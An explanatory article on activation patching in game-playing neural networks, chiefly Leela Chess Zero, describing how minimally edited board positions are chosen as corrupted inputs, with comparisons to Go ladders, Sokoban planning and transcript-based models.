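# Minimally edited board positions as corrupted inputs for activation patching in game-playing networks

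## Chess networks, puzzles and activation patching

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network matter for its output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. For a network that plays a board game, the clean input can be the position under study, and the corrupted input can be the same position with a single edit, such as an extra pawn, that turns the original best move into a mistake. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used pairs of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built around a neural network, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

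The pairs of original and edited positions were meant to test whether a strong network considers future moves or relies on patterns in the present board. An edit that ruins a move only because of something later in the line should strongly affect a network that considers future moves, but have little effect on one that relies on shallow pattern-matching.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

Chess players name a square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as an illustration, it is White's turn and the black king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White's queen guards g8, so the king cannot step sideways. White moves a knight to g6, attacking the king. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h column. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate along that column.

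A puzzle here is a position with a single winning move for the side whose turn it is. Lichess, a chess website, publishes a large collection of puzzles that its software extracted from games between people. Each puzzle comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides from that position. A "move" means one action by one player, so the principal variation of the g6 puzzle has three moves: knight to g6, pawn takes on g6, rook to h4. The target square of a move is the square where the piece lands. The first and second moves share the target g6, because the pawn captures the knight there, and the third move's target is h4.

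Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not. They also wanted the opponent's reply to be obvious. Jenner told Filan (2024) in the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that two good replies would lead to different follow-ups, so the researchers would not know which future move to look for inside the network.

The edit in the g6 puzzle changes h6. The figure caption labels h6 as the corrupted square but doesn't identify what is on it. On the clean board h6 must be empty, or the rook on h4 could not reach the king on h8, so the edit must have put something there. The procedure that generated the edits could add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move a piece other than a pawn. Moving a piece to h6 would also change the square it came from, so an added pawn is most likely. Its colour is unclear but makes no difference to the mate.

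With a pawn on h6, White's knight can still jump to g6 with check, the h7 pawn can still take it, and the rook can still go to h4. But the new pawn blocks the rook two squares short of the king, so there is no check or mate, and White has given up a knight for nothing. The edit leaves the first two moves playable as before and changes only the effect of the third.

### The network

The full Leela engine combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network's estimates to choose which to explore further. Jenner and colleagues left out the search and gave the network one position at a time, taking its output after a single forward pass (one run from input to output). Any consideration of future moves therefore has to happen within that pass.

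Even so, the network plays well. A Lichess account that used only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600, which Jenner and colleagues place clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) put the studied network itself on Lichess and got lower ratings of 2306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. They sampled its opening moves from its move probabilities to vary the games, which may explain part of the gap.

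As Sandmann and colleagues describe it, Leela's training games come from self-play in which tree search picks each move. The policy output learns to match the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and the value output learns to predict the result of the game. According to Jenner and colleagues, this particular network learned from searches by an earlier Leela model. Its training targets therefore reflected lookahead, and the network had to reproduce them without running a search. That gives a reason to suspect that it looks ahead internally, though a large enough stock of learned patterns might also be sufficient.

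The network is called T82-768x15x24h, where the last three numbers mean that it has 768 numbers for each square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads in each layer. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model that is also a transformer. Transformer language models split text into tokens and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Leela keeps a vector for each of the 64 squares instead. Every layer updates this vector, which is called the square's residual stream.

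The input consists of twelve 8 × 8 grids of ones and zeros, one for each type of piece on each side, plus a few channels for castling rights and similar information. Each square also gets a fixed 64-number code that marks the squares some type of piece could reach from it in one move. A linear map turns each square's inputs and code into its initial 768-number representation. The encoding labels the sides "player" and "opponent" instead of white and black, and it turns the board so that the side to move is always at the same end. The original network also took in eight past board states. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to play equally well without them, so that they could edit one board without inventing a history for it.

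Information passes between squares through attention. In each layer, each of the 24 heads computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 weights), and each square receives a mixture of information from the others in proportion to those weights. The 360 heads together compute about 1.5 million weights per position. Squares on a board have no sequence, and Leela's attention runs in both directions, so g6 and h6 can each receive information from the other. In a language model like GPT-2, a token can receive information only from the tokens before it. Researchers name a head by its layer and number, so L12H12 is head 12 in layer 12.

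Leela's attention layers have an unusual component, a small extra network that its developers call smolgen. It computes a term from all 64 squares and adds it to the attention scores before they become weights. A change on one square can therefore shift the attention between two other squares. Jenner and colleagues worked with the combined weights and did not try to separate smolgen's contribution from that of the original scores.

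### From squares to a move

The 15 layers feed two output heads, which are unrelated to attention heads. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head gives probabilities that the player will win, draw or lose.

The policy head turns the final vector of each square into two new vectors, one for the square as the start of a move and one for the square as its target. Writing a(s) for the first vector on square s and b(t) for the second on square t, the score, or logit, of the move from s to t is their dot product:

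logit(s → t) = a(s) · b(t)

That yields 4,096 logits, most of them for moves that no piece can make. The network sets the logits of illegal moves to minus infinity and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the remaining logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so they add up to 1. Pawn promotion needs extra handling.

The logit of the knight move in the puzzle thus depends only on the final vectors of the knight's starting square and g6. The vectors of h6 and h4 don't enter the formula, but the move wins only if h6 is empty. For the logit to reflect this, attention has to carry information about the h-file to one of those two squares by the end of the last layer. Activation patching can trace that information through the network.

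The value head, by contrast, draws directly on the whole board. It compresses each square's vector from 768 numbers to 32, joins the 64 results into one vector of 2,048, and feeds that to a small network with outputs for win, draw and loss.

### Three runs

The version of activation patching that Jenner and colleagues use takes three forward passes.

1. **The clean run.** The network processes the clean position, and the researcher records the probability of the correct move, here knight to g6.
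2. **The corrupted run.** The network processes the corrupted position, with the extra pawn on h6, and the researcher stores its activations.
3. **The patched run.** The network starts again on the clean position. At one chosen place, such as square h4 after layer 10, the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one from the corrupted run. The remaining layers then compute as usual, and the researcher compares the new probability of the knight move with the one from the clean run.

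A patch of this size replaces one square's 768 numbers with those from the corrupted position. The other 63 squares keep their clean values at that layer, and the later layers compute on the mixture. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the overwritten vector must have held information about the clean position that the prediction depended on and that the corrupted position lacked. If the probability does not change, either the vector was the same in both runs or it differed in ways that the later layers do not use.

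The researcher then repeats the patched run for every square and layer, which takes 960 runs per puzzle with 64 squares and 15 layers. The result is a map of the board for each layer, showing where an overwrite does the most damage.

Part of the map follows from the design. The two inputs differ only on h6, so patching h6 before the first layer reproduces the corrupted run, and patching any other square at that point has no effect. The policy head computes the knight move's logit from g6 and the knight's starting square, so after the last layer, a patch on any other square can lower the move's probability only by raising the logits of other moves.

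In the g6 puzzle, Jenner and colleagues found the strongest effect on h6 in an early layer, on h4 in the middle layers, and on g6 in the late layers. The large effects on h6 and g6 are unsurprising for the reasons just given, but the architecture does not determine the effect on h4. That square is empty in both positions, so any difference the network holds there in the middle layers must have come from elsewhere on the board. The rook will land on h4 two moves after the knight sacrifice.

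### Log odds

Jenner and colleagues compare such effects by converting the probability p of the correct move into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. They measure a patch's effect by the log odds reduction, which is the log odds in the clean run minus the log odds in the patched run.

Log odds suit the policy head because it uses a softmax. The log odds of a move equal its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other legal moves' logits. If a patch lowers the correct move's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the move's log odds fall by exactly 1, whatever its initial probability. The fall in probability would vary considerably with that initial value.

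To turn a reduction r back into probabilities, divide the original odds by e to the power r. Take r = 1.88, the average reduction from patching the 3rd move target square in layer 10. A move at 50% has odds of 1. Dividing by e^1.88, about 6.55, leaves odds of 0.153, and 0.153 / 1.153 is about 13%. A reduction of 1.5 divides the odds by about 4.48 and takes 50% down to about 18%. From higher starting points the same reductions look much milder:

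| Probability in the clean run | After a reduction of 1.5 | After a reduction of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 13% |
| 90% | 67% | 58% |
| 99% | 96% | 94% |

Jenner and colleagues quote the first row, where the reductions have close to their largest effect on probability. Their puzzles all start at 50% or more because they discarded any in which Leela gave a correct move a lower probability. In a puzzle that starts at 99%, the right move can still have a very high probability after a reduction of 1.88.

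The effect also varies widely between puzzles. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that some puzzles show no effect, while in the others a small intervention often lowers the top move's probability from 50% or 60% to something like 10%, a reduction of roughly 2.2 to 2.6 in log odds.

The same formula works for the value head, with the probability of winning in place of the probability of the correct move. Jenner and colleagues repeat their patching measurements this way in the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. For the g6 puzzle, the policy measure shows how much a patch lowers the probability the network gives to the knight sacrifice, and the value measure shows how much it lowers White's estimated probability of winning.

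## What makes two positions a minimal pair

Linguists call two words that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat", a minimal pair. That sound must account for the difference in meaning because the words are otherwise the same. Similarly, two board positions form a minimal pair if they differ by one small edit that changes the best move or the evaluation. In the g6 puzzle, the extra pawn on h6 changes one square out of 64 and turns a forced checkmate into the loss of a knight.

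Jenner and colleagues want a corrupted position that is similar to the clean one except for a detail with "an outsized effect on what move is best". *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applies their method to longer lines of play. It describes the edits in much the same way, adding that they should preserve the position's tactical complexity.

### Why the edit has to be small

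A patch does nothing where the clean and corrupted activations are equal, so it can only reveal what differs between the positions. If the positions differ only on h6, every difference in the network's activations, on any square and in any layer, must come from h6. If a patch on h4 then lowers the probability of the knight move, the activations on h4 must have depended on whether h6 was empty.

Suppose instead that the corrupted position came from a different game. The kings, pawns and threats would all be in different places, and attention would spread these differences over the whole board within a few layers. The vector on h4 would then differ in many ways. Overwriting it might well lower the probability of the knight move, but so might overwriting many other squares, so the drop couldn't be attributed to the h column. Jenner and colleagues say they use small edits because a very different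 board changes the activations in many parts of the network, and patching then can't show anything specific about look-ahead.

Patching between two minimally different positions can only locate information that differs between them. In both positions of the g6 puzzle, the black king is on h8, and the sacrifice works only because it is there. The network presumably uses the king's location, but patching with this pair can't show where, because that information is the same in both runs. Finding it would take another pair, in which the king's square differs between the two positions. A map of patching effects from one pair therefore leaves out much of what the network uses to choose its move.

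### Why the consequence has to be large

Now suppose the extra pawn lands on a square that plays no part in the puzzle. The sacrifice still leads to mate, and a strong network gives it about the same probability as before. If a researcher overwrites the activations at all 64 squares after some layer with those from the corrupted run, the remaining layers compute exactly what they computed in that run, since they have no other input. Patching a whole layer therefore changes the output exactly as much as editing the board does, which in this case is almost not at all.

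Patching a single square could still change the output. For example, two differences might cancel each other out in the corrupted run, and the patch might copy only one of them. But that change would reflect an artificial mixture of two boards and would be hard to interpret.

In the pairs that Jenner and colleagues use, Leela gives the correct move a probability of at least 50% on the clean board and less than 10% on the corrupted one, so the move's log odds fall by at least about 2.2. The effects of patching single squares don't have to add up to this total, because the layers between a patch and the output are not linear.

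"Best" can refer to the game or to the network's output, and the two may disagree. A pawn on h6 refutes the knight sacrifice regardless of the network's output. If a poor network gave the sacrifice the same probability on both boards, the two positions would still be a minimal pair in chess terms, but patching that network would be pointless because patching needs the output to differ between the boards. If the difference in output also matches the truth about the two positions, which a chess engine can check, patching probes something that the network gets right.

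An edit can also have a large effect for an uninteresting reason. For example, it can put an opposing pawn where it attacks the square a piece is about to move to. This can spoil the move immediately, and any player would see why. Jenner and colleagues screen out such edits with a much smaller network.

### Deletion, zeros, noise and unrelated boards

Deletion is the simplest of several other methods that change something and measure the result. A researcher removes a piece, runs the network again and records how much the evaluation or the move probabilities change. This measures the piece's worth in that position, but it gives no information about where in the network the piece matters, because nothing is copied between the runs. Removing a pawn can also create a minimal pair, but then the change in output only confirms that the edit has a large effect, and the researcher still has to do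 the patching.

Setting an activation to zero requires no second position. It removes everything the activation carried, including information that both boards of a minimal pair would share, such as the king's location. It is therefore broader than patching from a minimal pair, but less specific about which information mattered.

Zero may also be a value that the network never produces. Leela normalizes the residual stream, which gives the numbers on each square a standard spread before a learned rescaling. A vector of 768 zeros practically never occurs in an ordinary run, so the later layers have not been trained on one. Zeroing an attention weight is less drastic, because many weights are already close to zero. Jenner et al. and Cruz use zeros to cut connections between particular squares, but patch from corrupted positions to test whole squares and heads.

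A researcher could also corrupt the input by adding random noise to a square's initial vector. On a real board, h6 is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, but the noisy vector corresponds to none of these states. A fall in the probability of the knight move would show that the network needed an intact vector for h6, but not which fact about h6 it needed. Adding the extra pawn is a more exact test because it closes the h column and leaves h6 an ordinary square. However, noise works on any position without a search for a suitable edit.

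Activations from an unrelated position have natural values because the network produced them on a real board. They lack focus, as described above, but this is no drawback if the aim is only to switch a component off. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) prefers resampling ablation to replacing activations with zeros or averages. Resampling ablation runs the parts to be switched off on a different input.

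### Moving a piece and adding a pawn

Adding or removing a pawn changes one square, while moving a piece changes two. A row, a column and up to two diagonals run through each square. A piece that leaves a square can open all of these lines to the rooks, bishops and queens of both sides, and it can block up to four more where it lands. The squares it attacks change too. Moving one bishop can therefore change which side controls a dozen squares, even though the input differs in only two.

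A moved piece also complicates the patching. If the edit moves a bishop from c1 to e3, patching only c1 before the first layer produces a board without that bishop, and patching only e3 produces a board with two copies of it. Neither board matches the clean or the corrupted position. If the piece is a king, one patched board has no king for that side and the other has two. Patching both squares together avoids this. An added pawn doesn't cause the problem, because only its own square differs.

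Sometimes a piece can't be deleted and has to be moved instead. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) edits boards to isolate the parts of a fork in which one piece attacks the enemy king and queen at the same time. A legal board needs both kings, so Litman moves the attacked king to the nearest safe square, which leaves only the attack on the queen. Other versions keep only the check, or an attack on two pieces other than the king and queen.

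Litman's study compares edited inputs but doesn't patch between them. The network, Maia-3, imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Litman removed the output of one attention head at a time, recorded how much the logit of the move changed, and averaged the heads' depths, weighting each head by the size of its change. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.86 layers deeper for knight forks, 0.40 for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack on the queen alone.

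Litman suggests that the network may treat a fork as more than the sum of its parts, because 0.86 is more than 0.40 and 0.34 combined. Rook forks don't fit this as well, since the shift for the complete fork is 0.52, less than the 0.63 total for its parts (0.34 and 0.29). Moving the king also does more than remove an attack. It opens and closes lines and may leave the king safer or more exposed, which could account for some of the difference between the versions.

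Adding a pawn also has a drawback, because it changes the material balance. This hardly matters in the g6 puzzle, where the issue is checkmate, but in a quiet position an extra pawn improves one side's chances by itself. Unlike the value head, the policy head is partly protected from this effect, because its softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A change that raises the logit of every legal move by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

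A second edit that puts the same pawn on a square away from the critical line can serve as a control. If patches from that position have little effect, the extra material can't explain the effects of the pawn on h6. The control position could also be paired with the position that has the pawn on h6, since the two have equal material, but they differ on two squares.

### Playing a move

Playing a move on the clean board to produce the corrupted position makes a very large edit to Leela's input. After the move it is the other side's turn, so the board is flipped, and every piece switches between "player" and "opponent" and ends up on a different token. The channels for castling rights have the same value on all 64 squares, so if the two sides have different rights, all 64 tokens change. Many tokens stay the same only when the position is nearly symmetrical, as it is in the first moves of a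 game.

The best moves also can't be compared between the clean and corrupted runs. The knight move to g6 is White's, but it is Black's turn in the new position, so the corrupted run gives that move no probability.

Two positions reached from the same parent position by different moves avoid both problems. Suppose Black can move a rook from a8 to either b8 or c8, both empty. After either move it is White's turn and the board faces the same way. The two positions differ only on b8 and c8, as if someone had picked up the rook from one square and put it on the other. If the two moves involve different pieces, the positions differ on up to four squares, or a few more if one move is castling.

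Two positions reached by different moves from the same parent also reflect a choice that comes up in play. For example, one of Black's moves may allow a winning combination while another prevents it, and the researcher looks for where the network represents that difference. Both positions can occur in a game if their parent can. However, this method leaves fewer pairs to choose from, because a pawn can't simply be added on h6, and the parent position may not offer a second move that changes only the detail of interest.

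The size of an edit depends on how the network encodes the board. In a network that labelled pieces as white or black and kept the board in a fixed orientation, a typical move would change two squares and the input that marks the side to move. For the original Leela network, which also takes past boards as input, even adding a pawn would have been a larger edit, because the pawn would have to be on every board or else appear on the current one without a move to explain it. Before they removed the history, Jenner and colleagues tried filling it with zeros, with copies of the current board and with an invented sequence of moves. The choice usually made little difference, but in some positions the output changed a lot for no clear reason.

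### Changing the best move and changing the evaluation

An edit can change the best move, the evaluation or both, and each combination suits a different measurement. The pawn on h6 changes both.

Some edits change only the best move or only the evaluation. If White has two winning moves and an extra pawn spoils the better one, the best move changes but White is still winning, so patching should affect the policy head and leave the value head almost unchanged. If Black instead gains a pawn on the far side of the board, White's strongest move may stay the same even though White's chances of winning are worse. That pair would be of little use for studying the choice of move, but it could show where the network tracks material.

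In Lichess puzzles, the best move and the evaluation usually change together, because an edit that ruins the only winning move normally costs the advantage too. The exception is an edit that creates an even better move. If an edit puts Black's queen where White can capture it, the original line still works, but winning the queen is better. Patches from that position would trace information about the queen and not about the original line, so Jenner and colleagues discard edits that clearly improve the position for the side to move.

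A clean position with two good moves requires a different design. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two promising three-move lines, where Leela gives each first move a probability of about one half. The corrupted boards had to be compatible with both lines, and Cruz measured the effect of each patch on both first moves. These measurements can show a patch lowering the odds of one move while raising the odds of the other, which a puzzle with a single solution would not show.

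### A distant stone in Go

In Go, players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture groups by surrounding them. One common pattern, the ladder, works well as a minimal pair. The attacker chases a group diagonally across the board, and each attacking move forces the defender to extend the group, until the group reaches the edge and the attacker captures it. If one of the defender's stones already lies on the path, the group gains a turn when it reaches that stone and can escape. This stone, called a ladder breaker, can be far from where the ladder starts, and it determines whether the attacker should start the chase.

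Du studied ladders in Leela Zero, a Go program with a 40-layer convolutional network. As in the work on chess, Du ran the network without search. Du used 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair had the same beginning of a ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but one also had a single extra stone that acted as a ladder breaker. The network's probability for the move that continues the ladder, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

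Du patched activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it, and expressed the effect as a share of the whole difference:

effect = (log p(patched) − log p(no breaker)) / (log p(breaker) − log p(no breaker))

An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means it had the same effect as the stone itself. Each layer of the network has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19 × 19 grid of numbers. Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. Applied to the averages, that would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7% when Du patched it the same way.

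Information in Leela Zero can travel at most two grid points per layer in each direction, so in one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move. By then, channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards. The processing before and after that point is much more spread out. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help to form the signal in channel 118, but together they accounted for only 31.5% of the difference between the boards.

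In a further edit, Du moved one of the black stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel therefore responds to the breaker even when there is no ladder to break. This fits a detector for stones in a certain direction better than a move-by-move simulation of the chase. The original pairs could not have revealed this, because both boards in every pair contained a ladder.

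Du's pairs also show that what is best in the game can differ from what changes the network's output. A breaker matters in ladders of any length, but the network was much less reliable on ladders whose existing part was shorter or longer than usual, so Du used only two starting lengths. The main result covers only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Convolutional networks have to learn each orientation separately, and a related project found similar early channels for the other three orientations.

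### One changed move in a transcript

Some networks learn a game from transcripts and never receive the board. They take the moves so far as tokens and predict the next one. Jenner and colleagues mention such models for Othello and chess that learned to track the board. They distinguish that result from their own, because Leela receives the board as input and they ask whether it represents future moves.

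For a model that reads a transcript of moves, the obvious edit is to change one move, but this can change much of the board. In Othello, a player places a disc and flips every line of opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's own. A different early move changes which discs flip, and so changes the results of later moves. Some later moves may even become illegal, because a legal move has to flip at least one disc. After ten more moves, the two boards may have little in common. In chess the difference is often smaller, since a changed pawn move may affect only a few squares for a long time.

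Changing only the last move keeps the boards as close as possible. The two transcripts then share a parent position and end in different positions with the same player to move, like the two rook moves above. If the model reads from left to right, as GPT-2 does, all earlier tokens have identical activations in both runs, so only patches at the last token can have any effect.

Transcripts also allow a control that a single board can't provide. In chess, a player can often make the same two moves in either order and reach the same position. The two transcripts differ in two tokens, but the board and the best move are the same. If patching between them changed the prediction, the model would be using the order of the moves as well as the position.

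### Walls and boxes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle, so it is always the same player's turn. The player pushes boxes through a small warehouse until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Small edits can therefore have large consequences here too. Adding a wall to one open square can block the shortest route to a target and force a detour. Moving a box one square into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Removing a box is a more doubtful edit, because every level in Boxoban, the standard training collection, has four boxes.

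The main studies of planning in Sokoban networks change the network's internal plans rather than the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a chosen fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The predictions were far more accurate when the probes used the network's activations than when they used the raw board. Bush and colleagues then steered the player's behaviour by altering these plans directly.

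Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also intervened on activations in a network with the same architecture. They found channels in which a high value on a square means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction. Changing the channels for box movement changed the player's action in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for probe-based interventions. For the channels for the player's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

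One experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues comes close to editing the board. In a level they built, the network extends a route backwards from the target until it reaches a wall. Negative activations at the wall then spread back along the route and weaken it, and the network finds another way. To test this explanation, they left the wall in place and forced the activations on its squares to be positive. The network then kept the route and planned a path through the wall.

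A minimal pair would remove the wall from the corrupted level, so that the path was open. The researcher could then copy the activations from the wall's square in the open level into the run on the closed one. If the network again planned a path through the wall, the result would support the same explanation, this time using activations the network had produced itself on a real level. The researcher also wouldn't need to know in advance which channel carries the signal, and could patch other squares and later steps to trace it back along the route.

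## Choosing the position and the edit with a weaker network

Finding an edit like the pawn on h6 by hand takes chess skill and time. Jenner and colleagues started with manual edits because using random puzzles from their dataset as corrupted positions had made many parts of Leela seem important. Small changes that affected the best move for a non-obvious reason gave much more useful results. To average over thousands of puzzles, they needed thousands of edits, so they automated the search with a second, much weaker chess network. They look for edits that change Leela's output a lot and the weaker network's output very little.

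The weaker network, Little Demon 2, is convolutional and has 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as Leela. Jenner and colleagues use it first to reject easy puzzles and then to reject edits that ruin the best move for an obvious reason.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Jenner and colleagues start with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves. The player usually makes two of the moves, sometimes three and rarely more. The networks process the position before each move separately, and a puzzle stays in the dataset if it meets three conditions:

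1. The weaker network gives each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
2. Leela gives each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%.
3. The weaker network gives the opponent's reply, the second move, a probability of at least 50%.

The 10% limit removes puzzles that a network can solve with simple patterns. Before Jenner and colleagues introduced it, their results were promising but noisy, and the effects were often small. With the limit, the results immediately became cleaner, and effects they had seen in some puzzles appeared more reliably.

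Leela has to solve the puzzle because otherwise there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line. It might represent another line, but the researchers wouldn't know which one to look for. The condition on the reply makes the third move predictable. The g6 puzzle meets this condition automatically, since Black has only one legal reply and any network that excludes illegal moves must assign that reply a probability of 100%.

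About 22,500 puzzles remain, or 2.5% of the original set. Most of the others were removed because the weaker network can solve them. Lichess also rates each puzzle's difficulty from human players' attempts, but Jenner and colleagues preferred a weaker network because it measures what is difficult for networks rather than for people, and because the method also works where no human ratings exist.

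The filtering raises the share of puzzles whose first and second moves have the same target square from 47% to 83%. In most of these puzzles, the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be harder for the weaker network. The patching results are also stronger when the two moves share a target square, so an average over the dataset mainly describes how Leela handles sacrifices. In the discussion under their post, Jenner adds that the mechanisms they found seem much less common in random positions, though this is only an informal impression.

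### Two accounts of the thresholds

Cruz reuses this dataset but describes the selection differently:

| Condition | Jenner and colleagues | Cruz |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker network, player's first move | at most 10% | below 5% |
| Weaker network, player's later moves | at most 10% | none stated |
| Weaker network, opponent's reply | at least 50% | above 70% |
| Leela, player's moves | at least 50% | at least 50% for the first and third |
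| Leela, opponent's reply | none stated | at least 50% |

Both the first version of the paper by Jenner and colleagues and the NeurIPS version give figures of 10% and 50% for the weaker network. Cruz instead gives a "hardness threshold" of 5% and a "forcing threshold" of 70%, and attributes both to Jenner and colleagues. Cruz's figures may come from their code, which Cruz's implementation builds on. Outside the paper, one of the original researchers has also put the limit for the correct move at 5%.

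A dataset built with 5% and 70% would also meet the published limits for the first two moves, so the paper's description of them would be imprecise but not wrong. The two rules differ on the third move, which in the g6 puzzle is an immediate checkmate. Under the published rule, the weaker network gave that checkmate at most 10% even with the knight gone and the h column open. Under Cruz's rule, the network may have found the mate easily at that point and had difficulty finding it only from two moves earlier.

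Jenner and colleagues have released the filtering script, make_puzzles.py, along with the finished dataset and the weaker network. Running the weaker network on the dataset would largely settle the question. If the researchers used a 10% limit, some correct first moves should have probabilities between 5% and 10%. The third moves' probabilities would show whether the limit applies to them too.

### A few hundred candidates

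For each puzzle that remains, Jenner and colleagues generate every edit of three types:

- add a pawn of either colour on an empty square
- remove a pawn
- move a piece other than a pawn to any empty square

Each candidate position contains only one edit. If the edit moves a piece, the move doesn't have to follow the rules for that piece, so a knight can land anywhere on the board. After Jenner and colleagues discard illegal positions, a typical puzzle has a few hundred candidates.

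Most candidate edits move a piece other than a pawn. A board with 10 pawns and 10 other pieces has 44 empty squares. There are 88 ways to add a pawn, 10 ways to remove one and 440 ways to move another piece, for a total of 538 before checking legality. To keep the search manageable, Jenner and colleagues did not consider moving pawns or adding other pieces. The three types of edit they used were enough to find a good edit for almost every puzzle.

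### Three filters and a ranking

Write x for the clean position, x′ for a candidate, and m for the correct first move on the clean board. Let V be the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, according to Leela's value head. A candidate has to pass three filters:

Leela's probability: p_Leela(m | x′) < 0.10

Weaker network's log odds: logodds_weak(m | x) − logodds_weak(m | x′) ≤ 0.2

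Leela's evaluation: V(x′) − V(x) ≤ 0.1

The limit on Leela's probability ensures that patching has an effect to measure.

The limit on the weaker network's log odds is strict. A fall of 0.2 takes a move from 10% to 8.3%, or from 5% to 4.1%. Jenner and colleagues report that edits beyond this limit often ruin the move for an obvious reason, such as an opposing pawn that attacks its target square. The limit also removes edits that make the move illegal, such as taking the knight away from its starting square, because an illegal move has zero probability and its log odds fall to minus infinity. Cruz lists the legality of the old best move as a separate condition, but the limit already guarantees it.

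The limit on Leela's evaluation removes edits that create an even better move, such as the capture of a queen. But V can't exceed 1, so if Leela's V is already 0.9 or more on the clean board, no edit can raise it by more than 0.1 and this filter can't reject anything. This may well happen in puzzles with a forced checkmate. In those cases, only the weaker network can reject an edit that gives away a queen.

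Several candidates usually pass, and Jenner and colleagues keep the one that changes the weaker network's move probabilities the least. They measure the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the weaker network's distribution over moves on the clean board, Q its distribution on the candidate board, and M the average of the two, (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(m) log(P(m) / M(m)) + ½ Σ Q(m) log(Q(m) / M(m))

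where each sum runs over all moves. A move with a probability of zero adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they have no moves in common. It stays finite even when a move is legal on only one of the two boards, which often happens after a piece has moved.

### A worked example

The following candidates for the g6 puzzle are invented, as are all the probabilities and the placement of any pieces not described earlier. On the clean board, Leela gives the knight sacrifice 72%, the weaker network gives it 4%, and V is 0.70.

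| Invented edit | Leela's probability | Weaker network's probability | Fall in its log odds | Change in V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a black pawn on f7 | 3% | 2.0% | 0.71 | −0.65 | rejected |
| Move Black's queen next to White's rook | 8% | 3.4% | 0.17 | +0.24 | rejected |
| Add a black pawn on h6 | 2% | 3.8% | 0.05 | −0.80 | passes |
| Move Black's bishop to e7 | 4% | 3.9% | 0.03 | −0.75 | passes |

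The pawn on f7 attacks g6, so Black can take the knight with it and leave the h7 pawn in place. The weaker network's probability falls by half, well past the limit. With the black queen next to White's rook, the knight sacrifice may still work, but taking the queen is better. The weaker network's probability barely changes here, so only the limit on the evaluation rules out the edit.

The pawn on h6 blocks the rook's path to the king. The bishop on e7 also stops the mate, since it can capture the rook on h4. Neither edit affects the knight's jump or the pawn's capture, and the weaker network's probability for the sacrifice hardly changes.

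To rank these two, suppose that on every board the weaker network puts all its probability on the same four moves, with the knight sacrifice listed first:

| Board | Weaker network's probabilities | JSD from the clean board |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0%, 50%, 30%, 16% | |
| Pawn on h6 | 3.8%, 47%, 32%, 17.2% | 0.0005 |
| Bishop on e7 | 3.9%, 38%, 30%, 28.1% | 0.0125 |

The pawn edit ranks first, although the bishop edit has a smaller effect on the sacrifice itself. Moving the bishop makes one other move much more attractive and another less attractive. Ranking by the whole move distribution penalizes such side effects, which would otherwise also affect the patching results.

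### One edit for two lines

A puzzle with two promising lines needs a single edit that works for both. Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues had tried a similar experiment on a few puzzles they set up themselves, but said finding many such puzzles automatically is "not trivial". Cruz searched all 4,062,423 puzzles in a later copy of the Lichess collection and found the 609 puzzles, about one in 6,700.

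Cruz requires Leela to give each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, Leela must give one reply at least 70%, and then one third move the same. One of the two lines must be the principal variation, which has exactly three moves and doesn't end in checkmate, because Leela seemed to handle mate-in-two positions differently. The two first moves and the two third moves must have four different target squares, so that a researcher can tell apart the effects of patching them. The weaker network again has to give the correct move less than 5% and the reply more than 70%.

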